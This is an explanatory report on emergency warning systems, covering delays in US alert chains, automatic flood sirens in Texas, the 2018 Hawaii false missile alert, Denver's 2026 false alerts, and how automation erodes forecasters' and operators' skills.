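Bernfeld (2020), in *Obstacles to timely emergency messaging for acute incidents*, interviewed 15 US emergency managers in 13 sessions about what delays or stops an alert. Managers in all 13 sessions mentioned the time it takes to confirm a threat. The organisational problems they raised most often were too little training, managers who could not be reached and officials who lacked the freedom to decide. Bernfeld recruited many of the participants through personal contacts, so the interviews are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

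One manager described how a city without its own access to IPAWS, the federal gateway, sends an alert at night. A commander at the scene calls a dispatcher, who asks a supervisor to review the request. The supervisor helps write the message, then phones the city's emergency manager at home, even though the supervisor may have permission to send some alerts alone. The emergency manager sends a message to landlines and subscribers, posts it online and calls the county's dispatcher. That dispatcher notes the details and transfers the call to the county's emergency manager, who retypes the message, checks it and sends it to IPAWS. Sending it to IPAWS is step 14 of 15. If each step took three minutes, a modest assumption, the alert would go out after 42 minutes.

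Everyone in this chain may be doing their job properly. A second reader can catch a wrong street name, and the FCC recommends that more than one person check an alert to a large area. But the additional reviewers often know less about the incident than the person who started the chain. In Valencia, the senior officials mostly raised doubts about wording and legal powers that they could have settled before the emergency. Bernfeld's interviewees also said that the lack of prepared messages and agreed thresholds contributed to delays. One manager said that writing an alert within the old 90-character limit took six minutes on average.

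Fear of sending a false alert adds to the delay. Bernfeld cites a survey in which only 60% of emergency managers always warned the public after the Weather Service issued a tornado warning. One of them said that too many warnings make people complacent. The managers Bernfeld interviewed also worried about their careers and public anger, and some mentioned death threats. An official who sends a false alert personally suffers some of the consequences, while the harm from a missed event falls mainly on other people. That can lead the official to wait for much stronger evidence than would be best for the public. Valencia shows that staying silent can also end a career or lead to court, but knowing this may not help an official who has to decide at four in the morning.

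Some managers send an early alert that describes the danger as "reported" and promises more information. This is often a sensible compromise because it tells people how certain the official is and lets them start preparing. Sending the alert still requires someone who is awake and knows how to use the system. Fewer than 20% of approved state and local authorities had sent a WEA message by 2020, according to the federal audit that Bernfeld cites. An operator who rarely logs in may forget the password, or choose a familiar subscriber system when the emergency requires an alert to every phone.

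### Sirens triggered by rising water

One way to warn people even if officials are asleep is to trigger the alarm automatically when a river rises. A gauge sends the water level to a controller, which sounds a siren or sends a prepared phone alert when the level passes a preset threshold.

River Sentry builds sirens of this kind for campsites, hotels and RV parks, and had installed 104 along the Guadalupe by July 2026. When the river flooded again that month, six of them sounded at about 3:30 a.m. near campsites in Ingram, according to CBS News' *Did the newly installed flood sirens in the Texas Hill Country work?*. The company had placed the sensors between the river and where people slept. Fast-moving water damaged three of the sirens, but the company said they had served their purpose.

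This arrangement deals with two of the main reasons for delay, because the siren needs no approval and water at the sensor confirms the threat. The drawback is a short lead time. If a sensor stood five feet below a row of tents and the river rose nearly ten feet an hour, as it did on average at Hunt in 2025, campers would have about half an hour to leave. At twice that rate, they would have 15 minutes. A gauge further upstream gives more time but is a less reliable guide to what will happen at the campsite, so it is more likely to cause false alerts.

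Kerr County's new emergency management coordinator, Shorey Harmon, said he would decide when to sound the county's own sirens, using gauge readings and Weather Service reports. Stuart Gross, a code enforcement officer in Ingram, told Texas Public Radio that a system in which somebody has to push the button isn't "any good". FOX 7 Austin's *Kerr County installs first flash flood warning sirens under Senate Bill 3* reports that the mayor of Kerrville has said residents asked for an automated system.

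Gross has a strong case, given what happened in 2025. Harmon was the only employee listed on his office's website, so the new sirens could depend on one person, much as the old alerts did. If the system called Harmon when the river passed the threshold and sounded the sirens unless he vetoed them within a few minutes, he would stay involved without having to be awake for the warning to go out. But in 2025 such a system could not have protected Camp Mystic without a working gauge nearby.

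The same idea could have helped in Valencia. A rule that triggered a prepared alert when the Poyo ravine reached a certain flow might have prevented the argument over wording and legal powers. Officials would have had to settle both, and decide which towns should receive the alert, when they wrote the rule.

### What Texas has changed

Texas Governor Greg Abbott signed Senate Bill 3 into law on 5 September 2025. According to the Texas Water Development Board's *Senate Bill 3 Implementation*, the law covers the 30 counties in the governor's disaster declaration. The board must identify places there that flood often or severely and need sirens, and the city or county must then install, maintain and operate the sirens. The state provided $50 million, which can also pay for gauges, automated sensors and backup power.

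Funding and responsibility have both been problems. Officials estimated that Kerr County's system alone would cost at least $14 million, while the state's $50 million averages about $1.7 million per county. The Upper Guadalupe River Authority, a public agency that manages the river in the county, spent $1 million of its reserves on the first sirens and was still waiting for repayment in July 2026. It had planned eight sirens for that summer and a second phase for summer 2027 (Santos, 2026, *Upper Guadalupe River Authority prepares to install river warning sirens*), but six were in place when the flood came.

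*One year after Hill Country floods* (Morgan, 2026) reports that residents were still asking in June 2026 who would be responsible for the new system. County officials had only just agreed on how to divide the work with the river authority. The county already had the sirens, but Harmon called the plan for sounding them a "work in progress".

The Guadalupe flooded again about two weeks later, on 16 July 2026, rising more than 30 feet in three hours at Comfort, downstream of Kerr County (Chappell, 2026, *Flood sirens blare in South Central Texas as rivers reach perilous heights*). At least two people died across the state. Kerr County sent four wireless alerts and the city of Kerrville sent one. Officials sounded three of the county's six new sirens but not the others, because flooding in those places was minor (KSAT, 2026, *How new flood sirens and warning upgrades helped Kerr County*).

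Abbott said that better preparation had saved lives. It probably helped, but the two floods were too different to tell how much of the improvement came from the sirens. In 2026 the rain came in several rounds over days, often in daylight, and forecasters had been briefing local officials since the previous Sunday. The river also peaked much lower along the upper stretch where most people had died in 2025. People remembered that disaster and took the alerts more seriously. A Weather Service meteorologist said his office had not changed its approach to warnings, which suggests that the main changes were in how local officials and residents responded.

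Other counties had less help. The Associated Press found no wireless alerts from local agencies in Uvalde County, where a resident got out of bed at 2 a.m. and stepped into water. In Batesville, in neighbouring Zavala County, a woman with her phone on do-not-disturb woke only after a friend called five or six times. New sirens might not have woken either of them, since sirens are meant to alert people outdoors, according to the Texas Legislature's analysis of the law.

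### Broken gauges, unmeasured streams and closed roads

An automatic flood alert can respond only to water that its gauges measure, so a silent siren may just mean that the flood has not reached a gauge. In July 2026 Kerr County had nine gauges on the Guadalupe, including one on each of the two upper forks, which together run more than 40 miles. A cloudburst over a side stream could flood a campsite before any gauge registered a rise. The river authority hopes to triple the number of gauges if it can find the money.

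Gauges also fail, most often when people need them. They stand in or beside the river, where a flood can wash them away, and the upper valley has poor internet and phone coverage for sending their readings. As with tsunami gauges, software must not treat a missing reading as calm water, but if it treats every missing reading as a flood, a dead battery can set off the siren and wake the whole valley. A fairly safe rule would be to call an operator whenever a gauge stops reporting in heavy rain, and to sound the siren automatically only if the last readings were rising fast.

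Sirens can also fail. Abbott said one did not sound when first triggered before 4 a.m. on 16 July but worked five or ten minutes later. A river rising ten feet an hour climbs more than a foot and a half in ten minutes, so an automatic system should check that the siren has sounded and call someone if it has not.

Deciding what to advise people to do is the hardest part of a warning to automate. By the time the firefighter asked for an alert in 2025, water was already over the highway in Hunt, and an order to drive out might have sent families into it. One of the two people who died in Texas in July 2026 was driving. Going upstairs was good advice in Carlet, but people in tents or RVs have no upper floor to go to. A siren cannot convey this kind of advice. In Comfort, firefighters sounded their siren a second time, about an hour after the first, because some people had heard the first one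 and stayed where they were.

River gauges do not show which roads are open. During the 2026 flood, volunteer firefighters in Comfort watched the sensors but also went out to check low-water crossings and close roads, according to KERA News' *Heavy rain keeps Texas Hill Country under flood warnings* (2026). In Kerrville, crews used the river authority's new online dashboard of gauge readings to decide when to close bridges and where to evacuate people. An automatic alert could tell people to move to higher ground on foot and keep out of the water, which is sound advice in most places. Someone who knows the roads could then send an update listing closed bridges and routes that are still safe.

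## The false missile alert in Hawaii

Officials in Valencia and Kerr County were too slow to send alerts that people needed. On 13 January 2018, an officer at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency instead sent the whole state a false alert that a ballistic missile was on its way. His colleagues realised the mistake almost at once, but the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones, radio and television.

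Two investigations reconstructed the events of that morning. The state appointed a retired general to lead one, and the resulting report, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), gives an almost minute-by-minute timeline. The FCC ran the other and published its final report in April 2018.

### A drill that sounded real

Hawaii had started preparing for a North Korean missile in 2017. According to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018), a missile would take about 20 minutes to arrive. The military's US Pacific Command would notify the state about five minutes after launch, leaving 12 to 15 minutes to warn the public. Staff in the agency's round-the-clock warning room therefore practised a checklist designed for speed.

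The agency prepared in a hurry. *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report* (Hara, 2018), a wider state review, found that the agency had begun missile drills before it finished its plan. The agency had replaced its alert software in mid-December, and many staff thought the training inadequate. FCC staff reported that it completed the final checklist on 5 January. Even so, it had run 26 missile drills. *Botched Hawaii missile alert prompts advice on alert drills* (Associated Press) reports that six took place in the eight days before the false alert, a rate the FCC considered far above normal.

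The midnight shift completed one drill without trouble early on 13 January. Its supervisor then decided to run another, unannounced, during the change to the day shift, to train the incoming officers for an attack at a difficult moment. In the testimony *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, senior FCC official McGinnis (2018) explains that the midnight supervisor mentioned this to the day supervisor only minutes beforehand. The day supervisor thought the drill was for the midnight shift and was out of the room when it began, so nobody supervised the day shift's officers.

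According to MPR News (2018), the midnight supervisor phoned the warning room, pretending to be Pacific Command, and played a recording. The recording included the words "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also "This is not a drill", a phrase from the script for a real attack.

### A wrong click or a wrong belief

The checklist required staff to simulate most steps, such as sounding the sirens, but to log in to the real alert software and send a test message. The software's menu included a test missile alert, which went only to the agency, and a missile alert, which went to the public. One officer chose the public alert and clicked yes at the confirmation prompt. At 8:07, phones across Hawaii displayed the message, which the Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* quotes: "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS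 IS NOT A DRILL."

State officials at first said that the officer had chosen the wrong menu option, according to DW's *Top officials resign after false missile alert in Hawaii* (2018). The FCC concluded instead that he believed the attack was real. He said he had heard "This is not a drill" but not the word "exercise". The main evidence for this is his written statement, which the agency passed on to the FCC, as Maui Now reported. Everyone else in the room told Oliveira that they had clearly heard "exercise". Colleagues also said that the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before, and the agency fired him.

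The two explanations call for different safeguards. A confirmation prompt can catch someone who clicked the wrong line, especially if it names the action. Oliveira recommended that the prompt state that the user is about to send a real missile alert. But someone who believes a missile is coming will still click yes.

McGinnis reports that mobile carriers and most broadcasters relayed the alert within seconds, as the system's designers intended. Some stations did not carry it, but only because they had not set their equipment to forward such messages automatically. She says they will do so in future.

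### Where the 38 minutes went

Oliveira's timeline divides the delay into four stages:

| Time | Length | What the agency did |
|---|---|---|
| 8:07 to 8:13 | 6 minutes | Told callers and the counties that the alert was false, then cancelled it |
| 8:13 to 8:26 | 13 minutes | Answered calls, contacted news media and posted on social media |
| 8:26 to 8:32 | 6 minutes | Tried to reach FEMA, chose a type of message and got FEMA's agreement |
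| 8:32 to 8:45 | 13 minutes | Wrote and sent the correction |

The staff knew about the error as soon as their own phones sounded. By 8:08 the general in charge of the state's defence department had called and learned that the alert was false. A minute later, the midnight shift supervisor told the counties over a dedicated line that there was no missile.

The officer who had sent the alert sat without responding when a colleague told him at 8:12 to cancel it, so another colleague took his mouse and canceled it. This stopped the alert from reaching any more phones but did not notify people who had already taken shelter.

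The timeline shows no attempt in the next 13 minutes to send a correction through the alert system. A local news app told its users at 8:19 that the alert was a mistake, and the agency posted its first public denial on Twitter at about 8:20, where only its followers were likely to see it. The warning room's checklist left the media to the agency's press officer but, as Hara points out, included no step for calling the press officer, who made contact at 8:18. By the state's own estimate, a real missile would have landed by about 8:22. Anyone relying on official phone alerts would have waited another 23 minutes for the correction.

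The agency had no correction ready because the checklist did not allow for a false alert. It covered only an attack in which Pacific Command decided that the missile would miss, or the expected time of impact passed without news. The agency's planners had already noticed that the checklist needed an all-clear message. Oliveira concluded that the official correction would not have been delayed if they had written one in the previous two months. The agency had run three exercises in December, but its formal review of them did not recommend adding an all-clear message.

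Staff therefore had to choose an event code, which tells broadcasting equipment the type of emergency, during the confusion. They chose a Civil Emergency Message over a second Civil Danger Warning, the code they had used for the missile. They mistakenly believed they had to consult FEMA before sending it. Their call at 8:26 didn't get through, but at 8:30 FEMA agreed that the code was suitable.

Hara describes another misunderstanding, that the governor and other elected officials were mainly responsible for warning the public. State law requires the warning room to be able to warn the public "when directed", which leaves room for doubt about who gives the direction.

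On this timeline, the mistaken belief about FEMA can explain only about six minutes of the delay, although it has attracted a lot of attention. The state agency lost more time before it tried to send a correction and while it was preparing one.

Busy phone lines may also have contributed, although the investigations differ on how much. Hara's review reported that saturated mobile networks kept key officials from reaching each other. The FCC found that congestion did not prevent the agency from contacting local authorities or FEMA, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018), a news report published by a US public safety telecommunications council. The FCC blamed a surge of public calls that overwhelmed the agency's small staff. Employees had access to services that give emergency workers priority on busy networks, but none reported using them.

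### What changed afterwards

Hawaii made some changes within days, and the investigators recommended others:

| Failure | Change made or recommended |
|---|---|
| One officer could send a missile alert alone | The agency required two people to activate and verify both tests and real alerts |
| Test and real alerts were in the same menu, and the prompt did not name the action | The FCC recommended separate test and live systems and a specific prompt, and the agency asked its supplier to improve the software |
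| The agency had no correction ready | Staff prepared a template and added an all-clear option to the menu |
| Cancelling the alert took six minutes | The agency added a command that can cancel an alert within seconds |
| The day shift had no proper notice of the drill and no supervisor present | The agency required a supervisor to oversee drills, Oliveira recommended not holding them at shift changes, and the FCC urged care with unannounced ones |
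| The drill recording said "This is not a drill" | Oliveira and the FCC recommended removing the phrase |
| Staff thought they had to consult FEMA | The agency recognised that it could issue a correction on its own authority |

The agency also suspended missile drills. It had lacked a correction plan, but no federal rule had explicitly required one. The FCC later acknowledged that its rules for state alert plans did not specify procedures for preventing or correcting false alerts.

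Separating test and live systems lets staff practise where a mistake cannot reach the public. FEMA runs a closed test lab for this purpose. Separate systems would have prevented the Hawaii alert if the officer had misclicked during a drill. They might not have prevented it if he believed the missile was real, because he would then have had a reason to leave the test system and log in to the live one.

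Tests also have to stay separate from real warnings all the way to the public. On 11 May 2018, television and radio stations in Alaska broadcast a tsunami warning that was actually a test from the National Tsunami Warning Center. "No one pushed the wrong button," according to an interview in TV Technology's *The System Is Imperfect. There Will Be Other False Alerts*. Parts of Alaska's relay system are automatic because tsunamis leave so little time, and they relayed the test as if it were real. The false earthquake alert at Ridgecrest in 2020 also began as a test message.

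### What a second person can catch

The FCC's case for a two-person rule is convincing for this incident. The officer was the only person in the room who thought the attack was real, so a second officer would almost certainly have refused to confirm the alert. According to Hara, only some shifts already had such a rule.

The rule is weaker if both people can be wrong for the same reason, like the Nevada seismic stations that shared a failing link. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an officer mistakes a drill for an attack once in every 1,000 drills. At early January's rate, the agency would have run about 270 drills a year, so an officer acting alone would send a false alert roughly every four years. If a second officer made the same mistake independently, both would be wrong once in a million drills, or about every 3,700 years. But if one in ten of the first officer's mistakes came from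 a recording that also fooled the second, they would send a false alert about every 37 years. That is still much less often than one officer acting alone, but about 100 times as often as if their mistakes were independent.

A second person is most useful if they check different evidence, because someone who listens to the same recording can mostly catch only mishearings. For a missile alert, one officer could prepare the message while the other called Pacific Command back on a known number.

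The choice of second person matters too. The officer's colleagues told Oliveira they were not comfortable working with the officer in a two-person team. If he had been asked to confirm someone else's mistaken alert, he might well have approved it. A junior officer might also hesitate to overrule a supervisor while a countdown is running.

A two-person rule can also delay or prevent a real alert. A 90-second confirmation would take an eighth of a 12-minute warning, which may be acceptable for a message that will terrify an entire state. The bigger risk is that the second person is unavailable. Hawaii's warning room had four vacant posts, and its managers had told shifts to practise the checklist with as few as two people. In the first five minutes of a real attack, those two would also have to sound the sirens, call the counties and secure the building. If one of them left the room or froze,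 as the officer did at 8:12, nobody could send the alert. Many local agencies have no second full-time employee to confirm an alert.

The FCC limited its recommendation for real alerts to those that affect a large share of the population, such as a missile alert. This limit seems right, because a false alert to a whole state does far more harm than one to a few streets, and a state agency is more likely to have a second person on duty. The rule should not apply to cancelling an alert. On 13 January one employee could take the mouse and cancel the alert alone, and requiring two passwords might have slowed that. A message telling people they are safe deserves more caution, since a mistaken all-clear during a real attack could kill people.

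CISA's *Ten Keys to Improving Emergency Alerts, Warnings & Notifications* (2019) recommends that agencies add safeguards against false messages and eliminate delays in issuing alerts. These aims conflict whenever the safeguard requires another person's approval. A prepared correction or a separate test system avoids most of the conflict, since neither adds a step to issuing a real alert.

### Denver's three mistakes in 2026

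Eight years later, Denver sent three improper alerts within six months. CBS News' *Denver tornado alarms sounded by mistake when official "skipped" protocols, officials say* attributes the first to software and the other two to human error.

In January, officials tried to tell people within a two-block area to shelter in place, but the software sent the alert to the whole city. A city official told Denver7, a local television station, that the supplier had to rewrite some of its code. In April, an alert about a reported robbery also went citywide. CBS says an official sent it to the whole city by accident, but Denver7's *Denver announces changes to city-wide alert system after series of blunders* reports that the city suspected a technical problem like January's, so the count of two human errors is uncertain. An all-clear message then also went to the whole city and confused residents who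 had never received the first alert.

The third mistake was much more like Hawaii's. On 8 June, severe storms were near Denver and a tornado watch was in force, but forecasters had not issued a tornado warning. A fire department employee heard about an unconfirmed tornado from a non-emergency call and sounded the city's sirens by hand, although the city's protocol required him to verify the report first. One family spent nearly an hour in their basement before learning that the sirens had sounded by mistake.

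A city spokeswoman told Denverite that the siren system had worked as designed (*Sirens sounded ‘inadvertently’ during Denver tornado watch*, 2026). The equipment had, but the design also let an employee bypass verification. The city had given several teams access to the sirens so that they could respond quickly. The employee seems to have acted in good faith on weak evidence, so a confirmation prompt would probably not have stopped him.

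On 22 June, Denver announced that the National Weather Service must now confirm the danger before the city sounds its sirens for weather. This is a better check than a second signature from the same office, because forecasters have radar and other evidence that a firefighter taking a call does not. It could still delay the sirens if someone sees a tornado before the forecasters detect it.

The new rules for phone alerts are harder to defend. A local Wireless Emergency Alert (WEA) now needs at least three approvals, including one from the public safety director's office. Those approvals would not have prevented January's mistake, because the officials had requested the correct two blocks and the software did not limit the alert to them. Testing the software's targeting on a closed system would have been more likely to find the fault. Getting three approvals could also seriously delay a warning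 about a gunman moving through a neighbourhood at night.

Denver will now use a different notification system for most local incidents that don't involve weather. It targets small areas more precisely and gives residents more control over what they receive, but the city is asking people to sign up, as they must for Kerr County's CodeRED. If few do, even a correctly targeted shelter-in-place message for two blocks could miss most of the people who live there.

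## Keeping staff skilled when software issues the warnings

In Hawaii and Denver, people made mistakes that alerting systems then sent to the public. When software issues the warnings, staff have to catch the software's mistakes instead. They may do this badly if they seldom work out warnings themselves, because people learn to recognise unusual cases by handling many ordinary ones.

### How automation removes practice

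Suppose a forecaster handles 60 thunderstorms in a summer, 55 of them routine. The routine storms teach her how quickly storms weaken over the local hills, which gauge reads too high and what the radar shows when hail is forming. She recognizes the other five as unusual because they don't behave like the 55. If software takes over the routine storms, she has five hard cases a year and much less to compare them with.

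*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that automation can erode the skills operators need when it fails. The paper discusses industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the rest, which usually includes watching the system and taking over when it fails. But people recall knowledge less easily when they rarely use it, and they develop it only by acting on it and seeing the results. Operators therefore lose skill under automation, even though failures tend to require unusual actions that take more skill than normal.

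Bainbridge added that the first automated plants were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. A weather service could therefore automate its warnings and see no harm for 10 or 15 years, until the forecasters trained before automation retire.

Weather forecasters had heard a similar argument six years earlier, when computers began to supply forecasts that they could pass on unchanged. Snellman (1977), in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance*, called the result "meteorological cancer". Snellman, chief scientist for the US National Weather Service's western region, wanted better automatic guidance, but he saw that a forecaster could now come to work, accept the computer's forecast, put it into words and go home. He compared a forecaster who steps in only for critical weather to an athlete who plays in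 big games without ever practising.

He also noticed an incentive that still matters. Managers usually criticised forecasters who departed from the guidance and were wrong, but seldom praised those who did so and were right, so forecasters who wanted a quiet career had good reason to copy the guidance.

### Skill, awareness and overreliance

People often use "deskilling" for three problems that need different remedies. One is a real loss of skill, when a forecaster can no longer interpret a radar image however long they look at it, and the obvious remedy is practice.

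A forecaster can also keep every skill but lose track of the current situation. Someone with 30 years' experience who has spent the evening on the phone may not know which storm has been strengthening. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. An operator who must take over from software immediately has to act on very little information. A colleague's briefing or a display of the past hour might help with that, but even recent training won't help much.

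Overreliance occurs when an operator has the skill and the information but accepts the software's answer without using them. Parasuraman and Riley call this misuse of automation and link it to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Telling staff to pay attention is a weak remedy. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Requiring staff to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

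A warning centre could test skill, awareness and overreliance separately, because a forecaster might pass one test easily and fail the others. To test skill, the centre could give a forecaster a past storm to work through without software. To test awareness, a supervisor could ask the forecaster during a shift which storm is most dangerous and why. To test for overreliance, a trainer could put a plainly wrong draft warning into a simulated shift and see whether the forecaster accepts it.

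### What airline pilots forget

Airlines automated their cockpits long before weather services automated warnings. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 US airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had flown an average of nearly 18,000 hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. The researchers gradually removed the automation and counted errors large enough to matter in a real flight.

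The pilots could still control the aircraft. When they flew the arrival by hand, without the display that tells a pilot where to steer, they left the assigned course once in 48 attempts. They missed 7 of 48 speed assignments, but only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised flying this way.

The pilots did much worse when they had to keep track of the flight in their heads. Without the navigation computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival and approach without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three went below the minimum safe altitude. All of them had learned this kind of navigation in their original training, but none still practised it.

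Casner and colleagues then secretly switched off the system that reports instrument faults and made some of the instruments fail. When one altimeter began to give false readings, all 16 pilots remarked on the problem, but 12 still strayed from their assigned altitude. The 12 included all five pilots who had not checked the other altimeters in the cockpit and seven of the 11 who had.

The researchers also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, the pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew by hand with basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. This may mean that keeping track of what the automation does helps to preserve skill, but attentive people may also just be better pilots.

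The study tested each pilot once and had no comparison group who had flown without automation, so it shows which skills were weak but not how far automation had weakened them. An older experiment that Casner and colleagues describe supports the pattern. In 1971, researchers trained pilots, stopped them flying for four months and found that they kept their physical control of the aircraft much better than their memory of procedures.

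This is bad news for warning centres, where very little of the work depends on physical skill. An operator has to work out where a storm is heading, notice when a gauge contradicts its neighbours and remember what to do next. These tasks are similar to the ones the pilots found hardest.

### The fall in colonoscopists' detection rates

A more recent study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), found that experienced doctors' performance declined within months. It examined records from four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and the AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. The centres used the AI on some days and not others, so the same doctors still did some examinations without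 it.

In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unaided examinations (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI over the whole period, so something other than AI could have caused the fall. The patients differed somewhat, although adjusting for age and sex made little difference. Workload is harder to rule out. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors in a hurry might look less carefully. The researchers had no data on how long each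 examination took.

Another result makes a general decline more plausible. Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a smaller share than before they had the AI. The difference could be due to chance, but if the AI helped when it was on and harmed performance only when it was off, we would expect the share to have risen.

If the AI did cause the fall, overreliance is probably a better explanation than lost skill, despite the paper's title. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without AI, and the doctors are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what they had learned in 28 years.

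Medical evidence from elsewhere is more reassuring. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, describes a study by Okumura and colleagues that followed doctors at one centre for three years and matched more than 4,700 examinations. The doctors' unaided detection did not decline after the centre introduced the AI, and those who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The study team included developers of the AI, so an independent repeat would be valuable. The editorial wrongly says that the decline in Poland mainly affected less experienced doctors. All 19 doctors in that study had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

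*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Weather services should treat that study as a reason to measure their own staff's skills, not as an estimate of how much skill their staff will lose.

### What forecasters' records show

Researchers have studied this much less in forecast offices. *Human Factors Affecting Tornado Warning Decisions in National Weather Service Forecast Offices* noted that there had been little research into how office conditions affect the decision to warn. Most published figures group warnings by storm or time of day, so they can't show whether a particular forecaster got worse after using automatic drafts.

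Those figures do suggest that awareness matters. *Analyzing Tornado Warning Performance during Individual Storm Life Cycles* examined US tornado outbreaks from 2008 to 2014 and found that forecasters were less likely to warn of a storm's first tornado than of later ones, and gave less lead time for it. The share of tornadoes with a warning also fell overnight.

*Examining Subdaily Tornado Warning Performance and Associated Environmental Characteristics* (2021) found that false alarms were twice as likely after the day's last tornado had died out as before the first one formed. Forecasters may need more evidence to issue the first warning, and then become "primed" to expect more tornadoes. Expectation explains this better than skill, which doesn't rise and fall within an afternoon, although there may also be fewer clues before the first tornado. If software handled each storm until it became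 dangerous and then called a forecaster, the forecaster might be as unprepared for every storm as they now are for the day's first tornado.

From December 1975, Snellman's region scored each office's rain forecasts against the automatic ones and sent out a weekly ranking of the offices by how much they had improved on the software. That winter, forecasters improved on the software's forecasts for the later periods, up to about 40 hours ahead, by more than ever before. Snellman was promoting the scheme, and he had only one winter's results and no comparison region. Still, such a quick recovery suggests that the forecasters could still beat the software but had stopped trying.

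He also found that a standard score could hide the value of human judgement. In airport forecasts from 1976, forecasters correctly predicted 28% of the occasions when cloud was below 1,000 feet, while the software predicted 11%. Yet the two received about the same score under the National Weather Service's method. A centre that uses average accuracy to decide whether it still needs skilled forecasters could overlook their value in the same way, because dangerous cases make up so little of the average.

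These comparisons have limits. The pilots flew an average of 623 hours a year, while a county emergency manager may send no alert all year, so the manager's skills probably fade faster or never develop. A pilot also sees the effect of an action within seconds. A forecaster may wait until the next day to learn whether a storm produced hail and, if the storm crossed empty farmland, may never find out. The practice staff need also depends on the hazard. ShakeAlert's staff cannot step in before an earthquake alert goes out, so they mainly need practice in diagnosing faults, while tsunami and flood staff still make decisions while the public has time to act.

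### Fewer staff and more software

Human oversight requires somebody to be on duty. The US National Weather Service lost several hundred staff in 2025, when the federal government dismissed recent recruits and encouraged other employees to resign or retire early. Some forecast offices stopped staffing the night shift. The service later received permission to hire several hundred people, but recruits can fill a roster long before they develop the judgement of someone who retired after 30 years. They also arrive when the software's drafts are improving and experienced colleagues have less time to teach them.

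*Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, uses the term "never-skilling" for people who rely on AI before learning the basics. The term fits local alerting offices better than "deskilling" does. The National Academies point out that in small jurisdictions, sending alerts may be a part-time job for someone who works in emergency response only during an event. Such a person has few skills to lose to automation. Software that supplies a good template and a sensible map is probably a clear gain for them, provided they can recognise the occasional bad template or map.

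Whether automation relieves a staff shortage depends mainly on what happens on the busiest nights. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an office must issue 40 warnings in two hours during an outbreak. If a forecaster needs ten minutes to write each one, the work takes 400 minutes and the office needs four people. If good drafts from software reduce this to four minutes, the work takes 160 minutes and the office needs two people. But storms in an outbreak may merge and split, which caused trouble for the drafting software in the Oklahoma trials. If forecasters have to rewrite half the drafts from scratch, the work takes 280 minutes and the office needs three people.

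A manager who judges staffing by an average night may cut the third post, because two people are enough. During an outbreak, the remaining two will have too much to do just when the software is least reliable. The 2025 cuts were part of a wider reduction in the federal workforce, so they aren't evidence that software replaced forecasters. But better software could later make it easier to leave those posts empty.

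An agency can use the hours that software saves to relieve its staff or to justify employing fewer people. A useful sign that it is relieving them is time on the roster for training and for studying the weather. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. By that reasoning, it is a mistake to cut the training budget as the software improves.

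### How much practice an operator needs

If one automatic warning in 200 needs a person to intervene, an operator who sees 100 warnings a year will handle a real case once every two years on average. To handle one case a month, the operator would need 23 simulated cases over the same two years.

The average also hides long gaps. The table assumes that problems occur independently, and shows how much less practice staff get in quieter offices.

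| Automatic warnings seen each year | Average time between real interventions | Chance of none in five years | Simulated problems needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 years | 8% | 11.5 |
| 20 | 10 years | 61% | 11.9 |
| 4 | 50 years | 90% | About 12 |

These simulations can't consist only of faulty warnings, or the operator will learn to reject everything. If one simulated case in four contains a problem, the operator in the busy office needs 46 cases a year. At 20 minutes each, they would take a little over 15 hours, or about two working days. This seems manageable for a national centre. A county director with no deputy would find it much harder, and might do better with four problems a year than with a more ambitious plan that is dropped after a few months.

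One case a month is a reasonable target for illustration, but no study here establishes it as the right number, so agencies would have to work that out from results. They should measure how many faulty warnings an operator catches and how many good ones they wrongly reject. Overall accuracy is a poor measure because someone who approved every warning without reading it would be right 99.5% of the time. With only 12 problems a year, an operator who catches nine instead of 11 might just be unlucky, so a centre should combine the results of several operators before drawing conclusions about the training.

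### Replays and surprise drills

Warning centres can get many of these cases from their own archives by replaying river gauge or seismic readings, much as the Oklahoma trials replayed storms. Bainbridge thought a very simple simulator was enough to teach how a system normally behaves. But trainees need a replay that shows readings changing over time if they are to spot clues such as a gauge that stays fixed while its neighbours rise.

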